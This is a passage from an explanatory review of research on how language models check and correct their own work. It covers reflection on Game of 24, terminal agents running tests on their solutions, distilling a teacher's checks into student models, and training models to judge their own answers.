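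Checking an answer to Game of 24 takes only simple arithmetic, so R1 was presumably able to see that its answers were right. Asking a model for criticism seems to push it towards finding fault. R1's updated version did much better when it reflected within its own traces, where its final answers were slightly more accurate than its first ones.

Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the type of problem and its constraints before trying again. On Game of 24, this method changed 11% of all answers from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right, so R1's accuracy rose by one percentage point.

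A model that correctly diagnoses an error may still fail to fix it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight large models to write trick questions for a psychological test, had them explain what was wrong with the ones that failed, and let them try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. The models had been told that their questions were rejected, so they didn't have to detect the failures themselves.

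### Checking with outside evidence

A terminal agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, can run tests on its work, whereas a student that solves a maths problem can only reread its answer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured all four abilities separately in terminal agents. For ten models, they located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the official tests on it, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the results.

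| Ability | Measure | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a check | Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5 |
| Detecting errors | Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4 |
| Repairing errors | Detected errors that the agent went on to fix | 49.4 |
| Leaving correct work alone | Right solutions that passed the check | 90.3 |

The agents had little room to improve at starting checks. Their scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last. Their detection and repair rates imply that they fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions by checking them, far more than the 7% or 8% of errors that reflection removed for R1's students in mathematics. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the agents' ability to run tests is an obvious reason they fixed more.

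Passing the check was still weak evidence that a solution was right. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, because the agents' first solutions were so often wrong and the check missed some of the errors.

### Teaching students to check

Ordinary distillation includes the teacher's checks of its own solutions. Luo, Wei and colleagues devised a method in which the teacher checks the student's solutions instead. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution. The teacher then takes over the computer as the student left it, tests the solution, repairs it if necessary and tests it again. The researchers keep the attempts that end in success and train the student only on the teacher's part. This applies the principle of DAgger to checking.

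The paper compared this method with training on the teacher's complete attempts at the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student. The teacher was GLM-5.2 and the students were Qwen3.5 models. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first on a benchmark of terminal tasks like those in training and then on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that the training did not cover.

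| Student | Before training | Teacher's complete attempts | Teacher's checks on student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 26.6 / 62.0 | 27.7 / 36.1 | 36.3 / 59.8 |
| 27B | 46.4 / 70.5 | 55.1 / 64.1 | 63.3 / 72.7 |
| 35B | 38.2 / 65.7 | 45.3 / 53.5 | 49.8 / 70.0 |

Students learned something about checking from training on the teacher's complete attempts. Their scores rose by an average of 24.0 points between their first complete solution and their last, compared with 19.7 before training. After training on checks of their own work, the rise was 27.0 points, and they changed a right solution to a wrong one on fewer than 2% of all tasks. This training also improved their first solutions by 5.5 points, although the training text contained only what came after the first solution.

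Luo, Wei and colleagues tested whether it matters whose solutions the teacher checks by training the smallest student on the teacher's checks of solutions from four different models. The student scored 33.3% when the solutions were its own and 29.2% when they were the teacher's. Scores varied by a point or two between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But an advantage for the student's own solutions fits both the theory and Kang and colleagues' failed attempt to teach repair with the teacher's corrections.

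Models can learn to check solutions through reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One version earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The middle columns of the table below show how often each version correctly judged solutions by R1's 7-billion-parameter student, and the last two show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

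| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

In the two smaller models, training to solve problems improved judging little or not at all, but training to judge produced problem-solving scores as good as those from the usual training. The models trained to judge also wrote less, with the largest using about 1,150 tokens per problem, a quarter of what its counterpart trained the usual way used. At that size, however, both kinds of training improved judging almost equally, so the two skills may be less separate in larger models.

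Chen, Wang and colleagues also planted mistakes in partly written solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge solutions recovered from these mistakes significantly more often than the original model, while the model trained to solve problems recovered only slightly more often. This supports the idea that learning to judge finished solutions also helps a model notice errors in a solution it is still writing. Models of every size scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher when they alternated between the two kinds of training than when they trained only on solving.

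Training models to imitate verdicts on solutions has given more mixed results. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that an earlier study, *VeriThinker*, fine-tuned models to judge solutions written by others. The models' own responses became shorter, but their accuracy sometimes fell slightly. How a model checks its own work also matters. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3-4B filter its own solutions to make a training set, either by asking whether each was correct or by checking consistency, facts and correctness in separate stages. The staged checks led to substantially better scores on new mathematics problems.

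*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models try to disprove their own guesses. It adapts a classic psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to find the rule behind them by testing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers" and tests only even numbers may never discover that the rule is "increasing numbers". Only about a quarter of the triples that R1's 70-billion-parameter student tested were ones its current guess ruled out, and it found the rule in 35% of games. When prompted to try opposites, it found the rule in 46%.

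In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the moves it had made under that instruction, so that it would try opposites without being told. They then tested it on competition mathematics, telling it when an answer was wrong and letting it try again up to five times. By the last attempt, it had solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems and 40% of a harder set, while the original model had solved 33% and 30%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved by 7 and 2 points respectively, differences small enough to be chance.

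Training on a number game thus made the smaller model better at solving competition problems it had first got wrong. But the researchers detected the wrong answers for it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have doubted them by itself. In the formula's terms, they set *h* to 1 and measured *r*. A model that simply varied its answers more would also do better over six attempts.

### Teacher and student as checkers of the same work

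None of these experiments had a teacher and its student judge the same traces and then checked whether their verdicts were correct. *Mid-Harness* (2026) comes closest. It trained a student on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons of possible next actions for a terminal agent. Both models then judged the same options in 1,355 situations from tasks held out of training. Training made the student agree with its teacher on the best action more often, but reasoning about commands remained a weak point.

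A student scored on agreement with its teacher would get a perfect score if it copied every one of the teacher's mistakes, and would lose credit for spotting one. A proper comparison would need a mix of correct and incorrect traces, some from each model, and separate counts of missed errors and false alarms.

For now, the best substitute is to compare how well each model corrects its own answers. In Kang and colleagues' data, reflection removed 14% of R1-0528's errors and 8% of its student's. The teacher's remaining errors were probably on harder problems, which makes its advantage more impressive. But the two models were reviewing different mistakes, and a model that corrects more of them may be better at mathematics rather than at checking.
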